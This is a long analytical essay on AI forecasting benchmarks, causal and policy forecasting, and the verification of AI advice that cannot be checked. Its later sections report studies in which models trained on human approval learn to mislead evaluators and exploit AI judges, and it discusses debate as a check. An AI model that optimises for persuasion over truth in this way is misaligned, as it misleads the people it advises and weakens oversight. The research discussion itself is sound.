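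No current system has answered the same questions as the 2024 superforecasters, so the institute compares them indirectly, by their performance relative to models from the period in between on dataset questions and relative to the market on market questions. The market comparison favors the superforecasters if markets have become more accurate since 2024, because beating them by a given margin now takes more skill, and it favors current systems if markets have become less accurate.

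A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 article raised the opposite complaint, that the institute compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The median of a crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members, so the model faced a stronger competitor than a typical superforecaster. The complaint applies less to a system like Cassi's, which combines several models.

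The obvious remedy is to have people and bots answer the same new questions at the same time, as Metaculus does. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that professional forecasters had led the bots "by a large margin" in every comparison up to then.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, published in September 2026, superseded that evidence. Between January and April, ten Metaculus Pros, forecasters with excellent records on the platform, answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots could not see. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the machine team by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not influence the choice.

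On a question that resolved "yes", the bot team's score was 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability), so zero means a tie and a negative score means the Pros did better. The bots averaged −1.25, which is about what they would score if the Pros gave 80% to an event that happened and the bots gave it 79%. A year earlier, the bots had averaged −20.03, which is roughly what they would score if they gave that event 65% and the Pros gave it 80%.

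The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros' lead could easily be due to chance, and the bots may be slightly better. Metaculus also found that nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, and that the Pro team did better on 64% of the questions. The bots came close overall because they won many of their questions by larger margins. They did better than the Pros on questions with a numerical answer and worse on the other kinds, although the samples were small. The bots had not clearly improved relative to the Pros over the four earlier tournaments, so it would be sensible to see another result this close before concluding that the gap has closed.

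This is still the best evidence that AI has nearly caught up, because it avoids the most serious faults that Good Judgment found in ForecastBench.

### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete against each other. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The contest had hundreds of entrants, and its questions included the price of crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

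A contest like this is much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. The people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The scoring rewards those who were closest to the truth for longest, which probably suits a program that can revise its forecasts day and night. With so many entrants, some will also finish near the top by luck. The trading profits that some developers report could also be due to luck, since developers who lost money have less reason to report their results.

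One forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen made a similar point in August, in Telling the Future (2026). He compared Cup results to exhibition matches, although his company's bot had come third in the spring. But he had changed his mind since 2025 and now thought AI was close to human performance, mostly because of the amount of research a machine can do. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. He also saw faults, including that the systems could not read some web pages, were overconfident, and missed connections that other forecasters would have noticed.

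Some press coverage overstates the evidence. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, described AI forecasters as equal to the best superforecasters, but the institute compared them with the superforecasters' median forecast. In Metaculus' spring tournament, most individual Pros still beat the bots.

### The price in the prompt

An AI system can do well on market questions without much forecasting ability by staying close to the market price that the institute supplies with each question, which dates from ten days before the forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. In its July rebuttal, Good Judgment complained that the institute had not addressed whether the new leaders were doing something similar.

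*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tried to measure how much the entrants add to the market. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions by 11 August, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 entries would appear to beat the market by chance. Tested alone, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both appeared to beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argued that it was fair to test these two separately because other people had already singled them out.

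Dominus described the 442 as losing to the price they were shown. This slightly overstates the result, because the adjusted scores compare them with the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days later. The older price was easier to beat, but on market questions three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard still didn't beat it. Copying it would have earned a Brier Index of about 70.9 on those questions, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

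Murphy found a similar result using a different method. He compared five AI systems with a baseline that used no language model, only the market price for market questions and the historical frequency for dataset questions. His own system was the only one that significantly beat the baseline overall, and no system significantly beat it on market questions alone.

This criticism also applies to the superforecasters, who saw the prices too. One wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. On these questions, both sides started from other people's judgement and added a little to it.

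Weaker systems rely heavily on the market price. Dominus found that the institute's own simple models had a typical index of 51.5 on market questions without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Those models could not search the web, so the result doesn't show how Cassi's system would do without a price. Cassi's final step, which checks the forecast against the market, improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the 0.017 by which Cassi's system trailed the superforecasters in early 2026.

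Good Judgment also cited a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters kept their probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but the superforecasters' greater confidence improved their Brier score only slightly, since a 92% forecast would have scored 0.0064 instead of zero. The sample is also small, because the Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year.

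A government that wants the probability of an event with a busy prediction market can therefore look up the price, and today's AI will add little to it. AI forecasts should be more useful where no market exists, which is true of most questions a ministry or regulator would ask. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, a ministry could ask hundreds of questions it would never have paid a team to answer, even if the AI were slightly less accurate. But it couldn't assume that an AI system forecasts as accurately without a market price to draw on as it does with one.

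### Tests on past questions

Developers often test their systems on past events because waiting for new ones is slow. They give the system only information from before the event and see what it predicts. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues used this method to show that language models with web search could come near the accuracy of human crowds, and many later systems follow the same general plan.

Such tests are unreliable if the answer leaks, because the system then seems to have predicted something it has read. The model may have learned the answer in training, or a search may return an article published after the event. A web page with an old date may also contain a later update.

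A fairly small number of leaked answers can distort a comparison between good forecasters. Suppose a system has a true Brier score of 0.11, but finds the answers to 10% of the questions and scores a perfect zero on those. Its average falls to 0.099. That improvement of 0.011 is more than half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

Murphy needed several precautions to keep answers from leaking into his test. He used only questions about events after the models' training had ended. He limited searches by date and had a language model remove results that still gave the answer away. He also cut off data sources at the forecast date and blocked the websites that would later settle the questions. A check afterwards put the rate of undetected leakage at about 1.5%. If 1.5% of the answers leaked in the example above, the score would improve by less than 0.002.

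On 400 past questions from ForecastBench, Murphy's system had an adjusted index of 71.0, against 70.9 for the superforecasters. The test was careful, but Murphy was testing his own system on events that had already happened, so the answers could have leaked into its forecasts. Results from ForecastBench and Metaculus deserve more weight because their questions are about future events, which avoids such leaks.

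### Which questions the tests use

Even a clean test is of little use to a decision-maker if its questions are unlike hers. Good Judgment noted that ForecastBench's "market" questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which a sports database can settle. Good Judgment's clients bring problems with little data behind them, such as new geopolitical risks. Dominus found that about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means traders considered the outcome nearly certain.

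ForecastBench also has only yes-or-no questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out in April that most clients need a range of possible outcomes with reasons, and often need help working out what to ask. Metaculus includes numerical and multiple-choice questions, but all of those in its spring tournament resolved within a few months.

Users can already ask AI systems long-range questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper programs and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a 7% chance. Its reasons were sensible, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that nobody routinely counts cases. But nobody can score that forecast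 for many years, and a good record on next month's share prices is only weak evidence that it is accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists long-range forecasts among the abilities researchers still have to test, along with conditional and causal forecasts and forecasts of AI progress.

The institute plans to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026 and to add questions that forecasters answer with a range of values. It has not yet published the results. New human forecasts would settle much of the argument about the 2024 baseline. But Good Judgment warns that they too will soon be out of date if the institute collects them only once. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest in which forecasters can update their answers and public and private decision-makers propose the questions.

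## From forecasts to strategic and policy advice

A minister who is deciding whether to support a licensing law for AI developers has limited use for a forecast that the law will pass. She wants to know what the law would do and whether she should back it. Forecasting tournaments mostly ask how likely an event is, which is only one of four tasks that are easy to confuse:

1. Predicting an event. How likely is a serious AI accident in the next five years? The forecaster needs evidence about where the world is heading.
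2. Predicting it conditionally. How likely is an accident if the law passes? The forecaster must also work out what the passing of the law would reveal, for example that something had frightened the legislators.
3. Estimating what a policy would cause. How likely would an accident be if the government enacted the law, whatever the circumstances? The forecaster now has to separate the effects of the law from the conditions that tend to produce such laws.
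4. Recommending a course of action. Should the government enact it? An adviser also needs to know the alternatives, their costs, how other people would respond and what the government cares about.

### A law that looks harmful

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the world is either alarming, with powerful and poorly controlled AI, or calm, and nobody yet knows which.

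| | Alarming world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being in this world | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Probability that the law passes | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Accident risk with the law | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Accident risk without the law | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The law reduces the risk in both worlds. But legislators are much more likely to pass it in the alarming one, so its passing is evidence that the world is alarming. The law passes with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The chance that the world is alarming is 0.24 / 0.31 = 77% if the law passes and only 9% if it doesn't. The correct conditional forecasts are therefore a 24% risk of an accident with the law and 13% without it. A minister who reads these as the effects of the law will wrongly conclude that it nearly doubles the risk.

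To find the effect of the law, she has to keep the probabilities of the two worlds fixed. Statisticians write "do(law)" for the case where somebody imposes the law instead of merely observing that it passed:

P(accident | law) = sum over worlds of P(world | law) × P(accident | law, world)

P(accident | do(law)) = sum over worlds of P(world) × P(accident | law, world)

The second formula gives a risk of 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 12.5% with the law and 22% without it, so enacting the law cuts the risk by 9.5 percentage points.

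Conditional forecasts can also make a useful law look pointless. If legislators in the alarming world passed it with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8, the conditional forecasts would be 19% with the law and 20% without, even though the law would be as effective as before.

None of this settles whether to enact the law. Suppose an accident would do 100 units of damage and the law costs 10. On average the law prevents 9.5 units of damage, slightly less than it costs. In the alarming world it prevents 20, so the best advice may be to find out whether we are in that world and legislate only if we are. The minister didn't ask about that option, and an adviser who only fills in probabilities will not suggest it.

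### Testing conditional and causal forecasts

Some companies already sell both kinds of forecast. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a customer guide from the start-up FutureSearch, describes a tool that forecasts an outcome with and without a condition. It directs users to a separate function for conditions they control, such as how much to fund a project, because those raise causal questions. The guide also tells users that if the two forecasts are nearly identical, the condition is irrelevant to the outcome. This advice is risky for anyone considering a policy, as the 19% and 20% show.

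An AI system can forecast many combinations of circumstances separately and then weight them as in the second formula. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast. But the answer will still be wrong if the system leaves out an important common cause or holds fixed something that the law is supposed to change, such as the number of unlicensed laboratories.

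There is little evidence on how well any of this works. In about 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a better test.

Causal forecasts are harder to test because only one history happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) addresses this by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. Computer players play the first 60 turns. The forecaster then reads a long report on the state of the game and answers questions such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let both versions play on.

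Lee and colleagues have tried two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. Telling the models about the change brought their forecasts closer to what happened in the altered game. This held for all nine models in the main comparison, but the average gains were small, between 0.013 and 0.062. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one. With the real switch to a republic it scored 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. They infer that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". It seems to have responded badly, though outcomes in the altered games may also have been harder to predict.

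They describe these tests as demonstrations and have not yet released the matching set of ordinary conditional questions, which would show whether models can distinguish "if the law passes" from "if we pass the law". Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules instead of adapting as companies and legislators do.

Real experiments offer another way to test AI forecasts. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), language models read the study plans that economists had filed and forecast the effects. The economists released their results only after the models' training data ended. The paper covers 3,068 effects from 39 papers and reports small errors across many kinds of intervention. This is the most direct evidence that AI can do some causal forecasting about the real world. But many interventions have small effects, so the small errors are impressive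 only if guessing zero every time would produce larger ones. The method also works only for policies that economists can try on some people and not on others, which rules out a national licensing law.

Where a trial is possible, it's safer to use the model to make the trial's results more precise than to use it in place of the trial. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) warns that simply putting a model's predictions into an estimate of a policy's effect can bias the result, and proposes a statistical method to avoid this.

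### Long-range forecasts

AI policy often depends on what will happen years from now. In Freeciv, the nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. The second score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

More capable models may not solve this. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for a range of possible values instead of a yes or no, and scored how far the range lay from the outcome. In Freeciv, models with greater general capability tended to be more accurate at 30 turns (a correlation of +0.67) but less accurate at 210 turns (−0.42).

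To find the cause, the researchers simulated epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. The more capable models again did worse, with a correlation of −0.62. When the researchers made the growth linear but kept the sudden fall, the more capable models did better (+0.61). The problem therefore seems to be the combination of accelerating growth and a later break. Capable models detect the acceleration and raise the top of their forecast range to follow it, which makes it much too high if the growth stops. The same pattern appeared in 1,339 records of measles seasons in American states, which the researchers had not selected for dramatic reversals.

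Yes-or-no questions hid the problem because a forecaster who says that cases will probably exceed 1,000 gets the same score whether she imagines 2,000 cases or two million. ForecastBench also uses yes-or-no questions, so it would not reveal the problem either.

Telling the models what the data measured helped only sometimes. When Merrill and colleagues told them that a series showed COVID-19 cases in a named country, the more capable models did better again, but naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. Forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the inflation, but still extrapolated the trend and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high. In most of these tests, the models were given little more than numbers and did little step-by-step reasoning. A forecasting system that searches for news of a currency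 reform might do better.

### Forecasting AI itself

AI progress poses the same problem. Measures such as METR's time horizon have grown exponentially, and nobody knows whether or when that growth will stop. So far, though, good forecasters have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. Even the Forecasting Research Institute was too cautious about when AI would match superforecasters, announcing probable parity ten months before the date it had estimated.

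One possible reason is that skilled forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the present case. AI has few good precedents, and people who simply extended the trend have often done better. The errors could also be one large mistake that shows up many times, because AI abilities tend to improve together.

Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey of 421 people's forecasts for that year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast for the best AI score was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a test of professional cybersecurity tasks, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The respondents also underestimated revenue by almost half, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion when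 the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Most of them already expected AI to change the world soon, so general scepticism about AI can't explain these underestimates.

They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions with the results of a trial of novices doing laboratory work. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices helped by language models to complete three core tasks, but only 5% did. Revenue and cybersecurity scores exceeded the forecasts, while public concern and the help that novices got from AI fell short, so a minister can't correct AI forecasts by assuming that everything will happen faster than forecasters expect.

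It isn't obvious whom she should trust instead. In 2022 the institute asked 169 people, superforecasters and experts in particular fields, about long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, but those questions cover only the first three years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argued that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

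Mistakes about AI progress carry over into policy advice. In the licensing example, suppose the true probability of the alarming world is 0.6 and the adviser puts it at 0.3. The law would then cut the risk from 34% to 20%, preventing 14 units of damage at a cost of 10, so the government should enact it. The adviser, expecting a benefit of 9.5, would recommend against it, even with a perfect understanding of the law. Telling an AI system to assume rapid progress apparently doesn't fix this because, according to researchers at the institute, the system just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow.

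### Scenarios and open-source intelligence

Two of the tools in Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) are meant for questions that a single probability does not answer. "Scenario planning on tap" would let a user describe a situation and a possible action, such as passing the licensing law. The system would ask about details and identify the main actors. It would then simulate what happens next, with language models playing the legislators and companies, as in a role-playing game, and another model, the "game master", deciding what follows from their choices. It would repeat this hundreds of times, look for patterns and report how likely different outcomes are and where a small change could alter the result. The user could then change the action and run the simulation again.

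The Freeciv researchers also change one thing and run the story again, but the rules of the game determine what follows, whereas in a scenario tool the game master does. If the game master wrongly assumes that companies will obey the law, they will obey it in most of the 500 runs. Adding more runs measures that assumption more precisely but provides no new evidence about companies. Forethought recognises that bias in the tool would distort everything that relies on its results, and that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. It suggests testing the tool on historical situations and comparing its near-term results with forecasts.

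It also argues that a tool with little validation could still be useful, because scenario planning has always aimed more to broaden people's thinking than to predict. That seems right as long as the tool doesn't show percentages beside its scenarios, because a minister who reads that the law failed in 31% of simulations will probably treat the number as a forecast.

The other tool would automate open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of publicly available information. A user could click on any reported action or statement and get about a page on the likely incentives behind it and what it suggests about non-public facts. The system would keep a database on people and organisations and compare each news story with it to draw new inferences. If a company blamed a foreign government for a hack and its competitors blamed an insider, the system might give these explanations probabilities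 of 23% and 77%, show the evidence for each and let readers enter their own starting assumptions.

In the licensing example, this tool would help the minister find out whether the world is alarming or calm, but the best evidence might be a company's private record of near-accidents. Forethought accepts that such analysis is often most valuable where the most information is hidden, and that widespread use would give organisations more reason to choose carefully what they reveal. It still expects the tool to do more good than harm, because people currently make such poor use of public information, but says it isn't confident.

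### Tests of strategic judgement

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) is the most careful comparison of people and AI on a business judgement. It compared their predictions of which of 30 American technology projects, then raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, would raise the most. The projects had launched after the models' training ended, and the researchers registered every prediction before the results were known, so no prediction could draw on the results.

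About twenty models each made 870 comparisons, judging every pair of the 30 projects in both orders. The researchers divided the same comparisons among 346 people with managerial experience. Three investors with MBA training ranked all the projects on camera, without digital help. The models and people all worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the money raised. The investors' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.19. Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor, although the paper elsewhere gives that investor's figure as about 60%.

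The lead over the managers is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and that comparison is between the best of about twenty models and the best of only three investors, both picked after the results were known. In a second round with 26 projects and only models taking part, Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest, but their correlations were lower.

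The managers also did much better at picking the top projects, which an investor might care about more. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and most of the money went to a few. The five projects the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five, while the best investor's five raised 50% as much. The managers had apparently recognised the big successes and put the mediocre projects in nearly random order. Several models did about as well as the managers. Averaging the ranking from Gemini, the best model, with the best investor's lowered the correlation to 0.67, so adding human judgement did not help.

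Although the study is presented as being about strategy, it tests the prediction of events. Nobody had to say what a venture should do differently or how its competitors would react. Csaszar and colleagues note that some strategy scholars think the hard part is inventing a new theory of what might work, often where no relevant data exist, and they concede that their task may not have required this. The study does suggest that AI could help sort a long list of proposals when people have described them all in the same way and the public decides which succeed. That is somewhat like an official's task in choosing among grant applications, but unlike a government's task in negotiating with a rival.

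In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026), of the research institute RAND, studied rivalry by giving strategy scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, having them react to one another's moves and then discussing the lessons with them. He hypothesises about a future in which governments take strategic guidance from AI models that mostly play against other models. The exercises suggested that such models would trade dozens of moves a day, constantly probing for an advantage, and could spiral towards conflict even while aware of the danger of escalation. Advice that is good for one country can be part of an exchange that is bad for both, so testing each recommendation separately would miss the problem.

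This evidence is anecdotal, as Mazarr says, because he ran only a few scenarios with a few models. He also had no human players in the same scenarios, so it's hard to know whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

### AI intellectuals

Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for analysing decisions, argued in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025) that developers could use existing technology to build systems that do the work of policy analysts, management consultants and public intellectuals. Such a system might assess which companies should dismiss their chief executives, or which forms of government are best for economic growth.

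He mainly argues that the people who do this well have no special access. The writers and forecasters he trusts mostly read public information and think about it carefully, which AI can plausibly imitate. He also thinks executives are easier to beat at strategy than their status suggests, because most spend less than a fifth of their time on it and got their jobs for many other skills. He expects the systems to improve gradually, as driver assistance has, and to be useful well before they are excellent.

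People often argue that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Gooen points out that AI has also become better at writing clear documentation and elegant code, which no automatic test can fully judge. To assess strategic ability, he suggests testing whether a system can forecast, do well in a game such as Civilization, and predict what particular experts would conclude after deliberating.

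Each of these checks leaves something out. AI now forecasts ordinary events very well, but the licensing example shows that a perfect forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy. The Freeciv results are modest so far. A system that predicts experts' conclusions will also reproduce their mistakes. In earlier work, a language model's ratings of start-ups had a correlation of 0.52 with those of venture capitalists, but Csaszar and colleagues point out that they could both have been wrong in the same way. A reader who replied to Gooen was open to the idea that AI might answer his questions better than the people who answer them now, but thought testing it would be the tricky part.

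Gooen is less sure that better answers would change much. He writes that conventional wisdom is often decent, and that leaders often make bad decisions because of stubbornness or a conflict of interest, ignoring somebody who has already recommended the right choice. He guesses that a company which improved its high-level strategy by 20% might raise its profits by only 0.5%. The numbers are illustrative, and a government making a few irreversible decisions about AI could gain far more from getting one of them right. But the minister in the example may already have an official who understands the law, and an AI system that agrees with him will help only if she is more willing to listen to it than to him.

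## Checking and trusting advice that cannot be verified

Suppose the minister does listen to an AI adviser, and it tells her that the licensing law's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. If she follows the advice, she will never see what the law would have done. Neither a serious accident two years later nor ten years without one would prove whether the adviser was right, because an accident is possible but not certain with or without the law.

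What she lacks is ground truth to check the advice against. Some tasks supply much more of it than others.

| Task | When the answer arrives | What developers can check against |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for tomorrow | The next day | Thousands of outcomes |
| Forecast for the next 1 to 12 months | Within a year | Outcomes, but far fewer |
| Forecast beyond a year | Often after the decision | People's opinion of the reasoning |
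| Policy advice | Only for the policy that the government chose | Trials and comparisons, where they exist |
| Conceptual or moral question | Perhaps never | People's opinion, with no agreed method |

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden expected developers to train AI forecasters differently depending on how far ahead they forecast. For tomorrow's news, AI systems can write the questions, forecast the answers and score them the next day, which gives a model enough practice to learn rules of thumb that nobody could put into words. Over a few months there are fewer outcomes, but still enough to learn which styles of reasoning work. Beyond a year, developers have to rely on people to judge whether the reasoning is good.

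### When approval stands in for truth

People tend to approve of true answers, but also of merely persuasive ones, so a tool trained on their approval may drift towards persuasion. This drift is an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes a worse guide once people start optimising for it. Forethought uses the term *epistemic misalignment* for a tool that steers its users' beliefs away from the truth in ways they don't notice.

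A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that

approval = truth + persuasiveness

and that the two parts are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves). Suppose also that persuasiveness varies twice as much from answer to answer, with a standard deviation of 2 against 1 for truth. The variances are then 4 and 1. If a developer selects answers by their approval alone, the gain divides in proportion to these variances:

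expected gain in truth = gain in approval × 1 / (1 + 4) = one fifth of the gain in approval

An answer with an approval score five points above average is, on average, one point truer and four points more persuasive. If the developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest approval score, she can expect to gain about 5.6 points of approval but only 1.1 points of truth. If she selected directly for truth, she could expect to gain 2.5 points of it.

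*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general formula and notes that, under these assumptions, more approval always brings more truth on average. In its experiments, the true score rose and then fell as training continued, so actual results can be worse than the calculation predicts.

That can happen if extreme persuasiveness is more common than a bell curve implies. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, selecting ever harder on their sum eventually brings no gain in true value. The top answers then score highly almost entirely because of the error.

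Truth and persuasiveness may also conflict. If their correlation is *r*, the share of the gain that goes to truth becomes (1 + 2*r*) / (5 + 4*r*). At *r* = −0.5 the share is zero, and below that, selecting for approval makes the answers less true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of such a conflict. The study tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and better prompts raised it by up to 27%, but where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. However, the researchers were trying to make the models persuasive, which an honest developer of advisers wouldn't do on purpose.

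Developers might train a model to mislead people by accident. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that rewarding models for human approval taught them to convince evaluators even when their answers were wrong. Rewarding only correct answers made this much less common, but that requires knowing the correct answers.

### AI systems judging AI systems

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use one AI model to judge another. The judge makes mistakes, which the model being judged learns to exploit. Checking the judge requires another judge, which also makes mistakes and needs checking. Forethought asks whether small errors in the first systems shrink or grow from one system to the next.

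*Can AI do philosophy?*, which Bentham's Bulldog wrote during a visit to Forethought, suggests that philosophers could grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best systems could grade their successors, and so on. This relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce, which is plausible, since many people can see that a great philosopher's work is good without being able to match it. But the article concedes that the best possible follower of Kant and the best possible utilitarian might reason equally well and still disagree. The process would then produce more skilled philosophers without bringing them closer to the truth. On Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse also doubted that such repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

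Wei Dai thinks the difficulty is more basic. His essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. Unlike a mathematical argument, which a proof can end, a philosophical one may continue past any fixed number of rounds. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can keep revising its answer. Even if it eventually settles on the right one, an observer can never tell whether it has done so yet.

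This makes it hard to train a model to do philosophy. Dai describes philosophers as proposing arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how they do both. A model might learn to evaluate arguments from examples, but truly new ideas are rare, so it would have few examples of those to learn from, and nobody can observe the changes in a philosopher's outlook. A developer could train a model only to evaluate arguments and then search for the ones it scores highest, but this would again select for approval, and Dai sees no reason to be confident that it would end well.

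One reader suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and relying on them once they agree with each other and with careful human reasoning. Dai replied that the models could all fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test.

Dai's argument shows that we might not find out whether AI is bad at philosophy, not that it will be. The same is true of human philosophers. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that answers important moral questions correctly, and that even if it fell short, AI would probably get closer than people do. The 60% is a guess, and if Dai is right, it would be hard to find a better estimate.

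### Debate and decomposed arguments

A developer can give the judge more help instead of looking for a better judge. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend when a capable opponent is looking for the flaw. They usually compare debate with a single adviser, whom they assign to argue for the right answer half the time.

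*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared AI debate with a single AI adviser on claims about COVID-19. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, and recorded 448 sessions of each kind. Debate raised the share of correct judgements from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with a single adviser the share fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser did most damage when it argued against people who had started out right, only 49.3% of whom were still right afterwards.

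However, a real adviser should be right more than half the time. Their figures imply that people reached the right answer in about 84% of sessions with a correct adviser and 37% of those with a wrong one. If people responded to the arguments in the same way, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have led them to the right answer more often than the debate did. Debate is therefore most useful when the adviser may be unreliable, or when nobody knows how reliable it is, as with advice that cannot be verified.

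A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used stronger models and less familiar subjects. Its five experiments involved 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. Pooling several people's verdicts in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real improvements, but each question had only two possible answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

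Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain the difference. On programming and logic puzzles, adding an AI critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so the method can need little compute. But someone building a policy adviser would have no known correct answers to test whether the critic is better than the judge.

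Rhetorical tricks can also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the right person. The study used only debates in which the trick changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so everyday rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training an AI to win debates would favour tricks that work.

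A related idea is decomposition, in which the adviser breaks its argument into small steps and people check a sample of them. Finnveden hopes that this would let people believe well-supported claims while doubting the rest. Checking a sample works best when a mistake leaves many bad steps. If a twenty-step argument contains one bad step, someone who checks five steps at random has only a 25% chance of finding it. Small doubts also add up, even when every step looks fine. If each of the twenty steps is independently 97% likely to be right, the whole argument has only a 54% chance of being sound.

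### Learning from questions with answers

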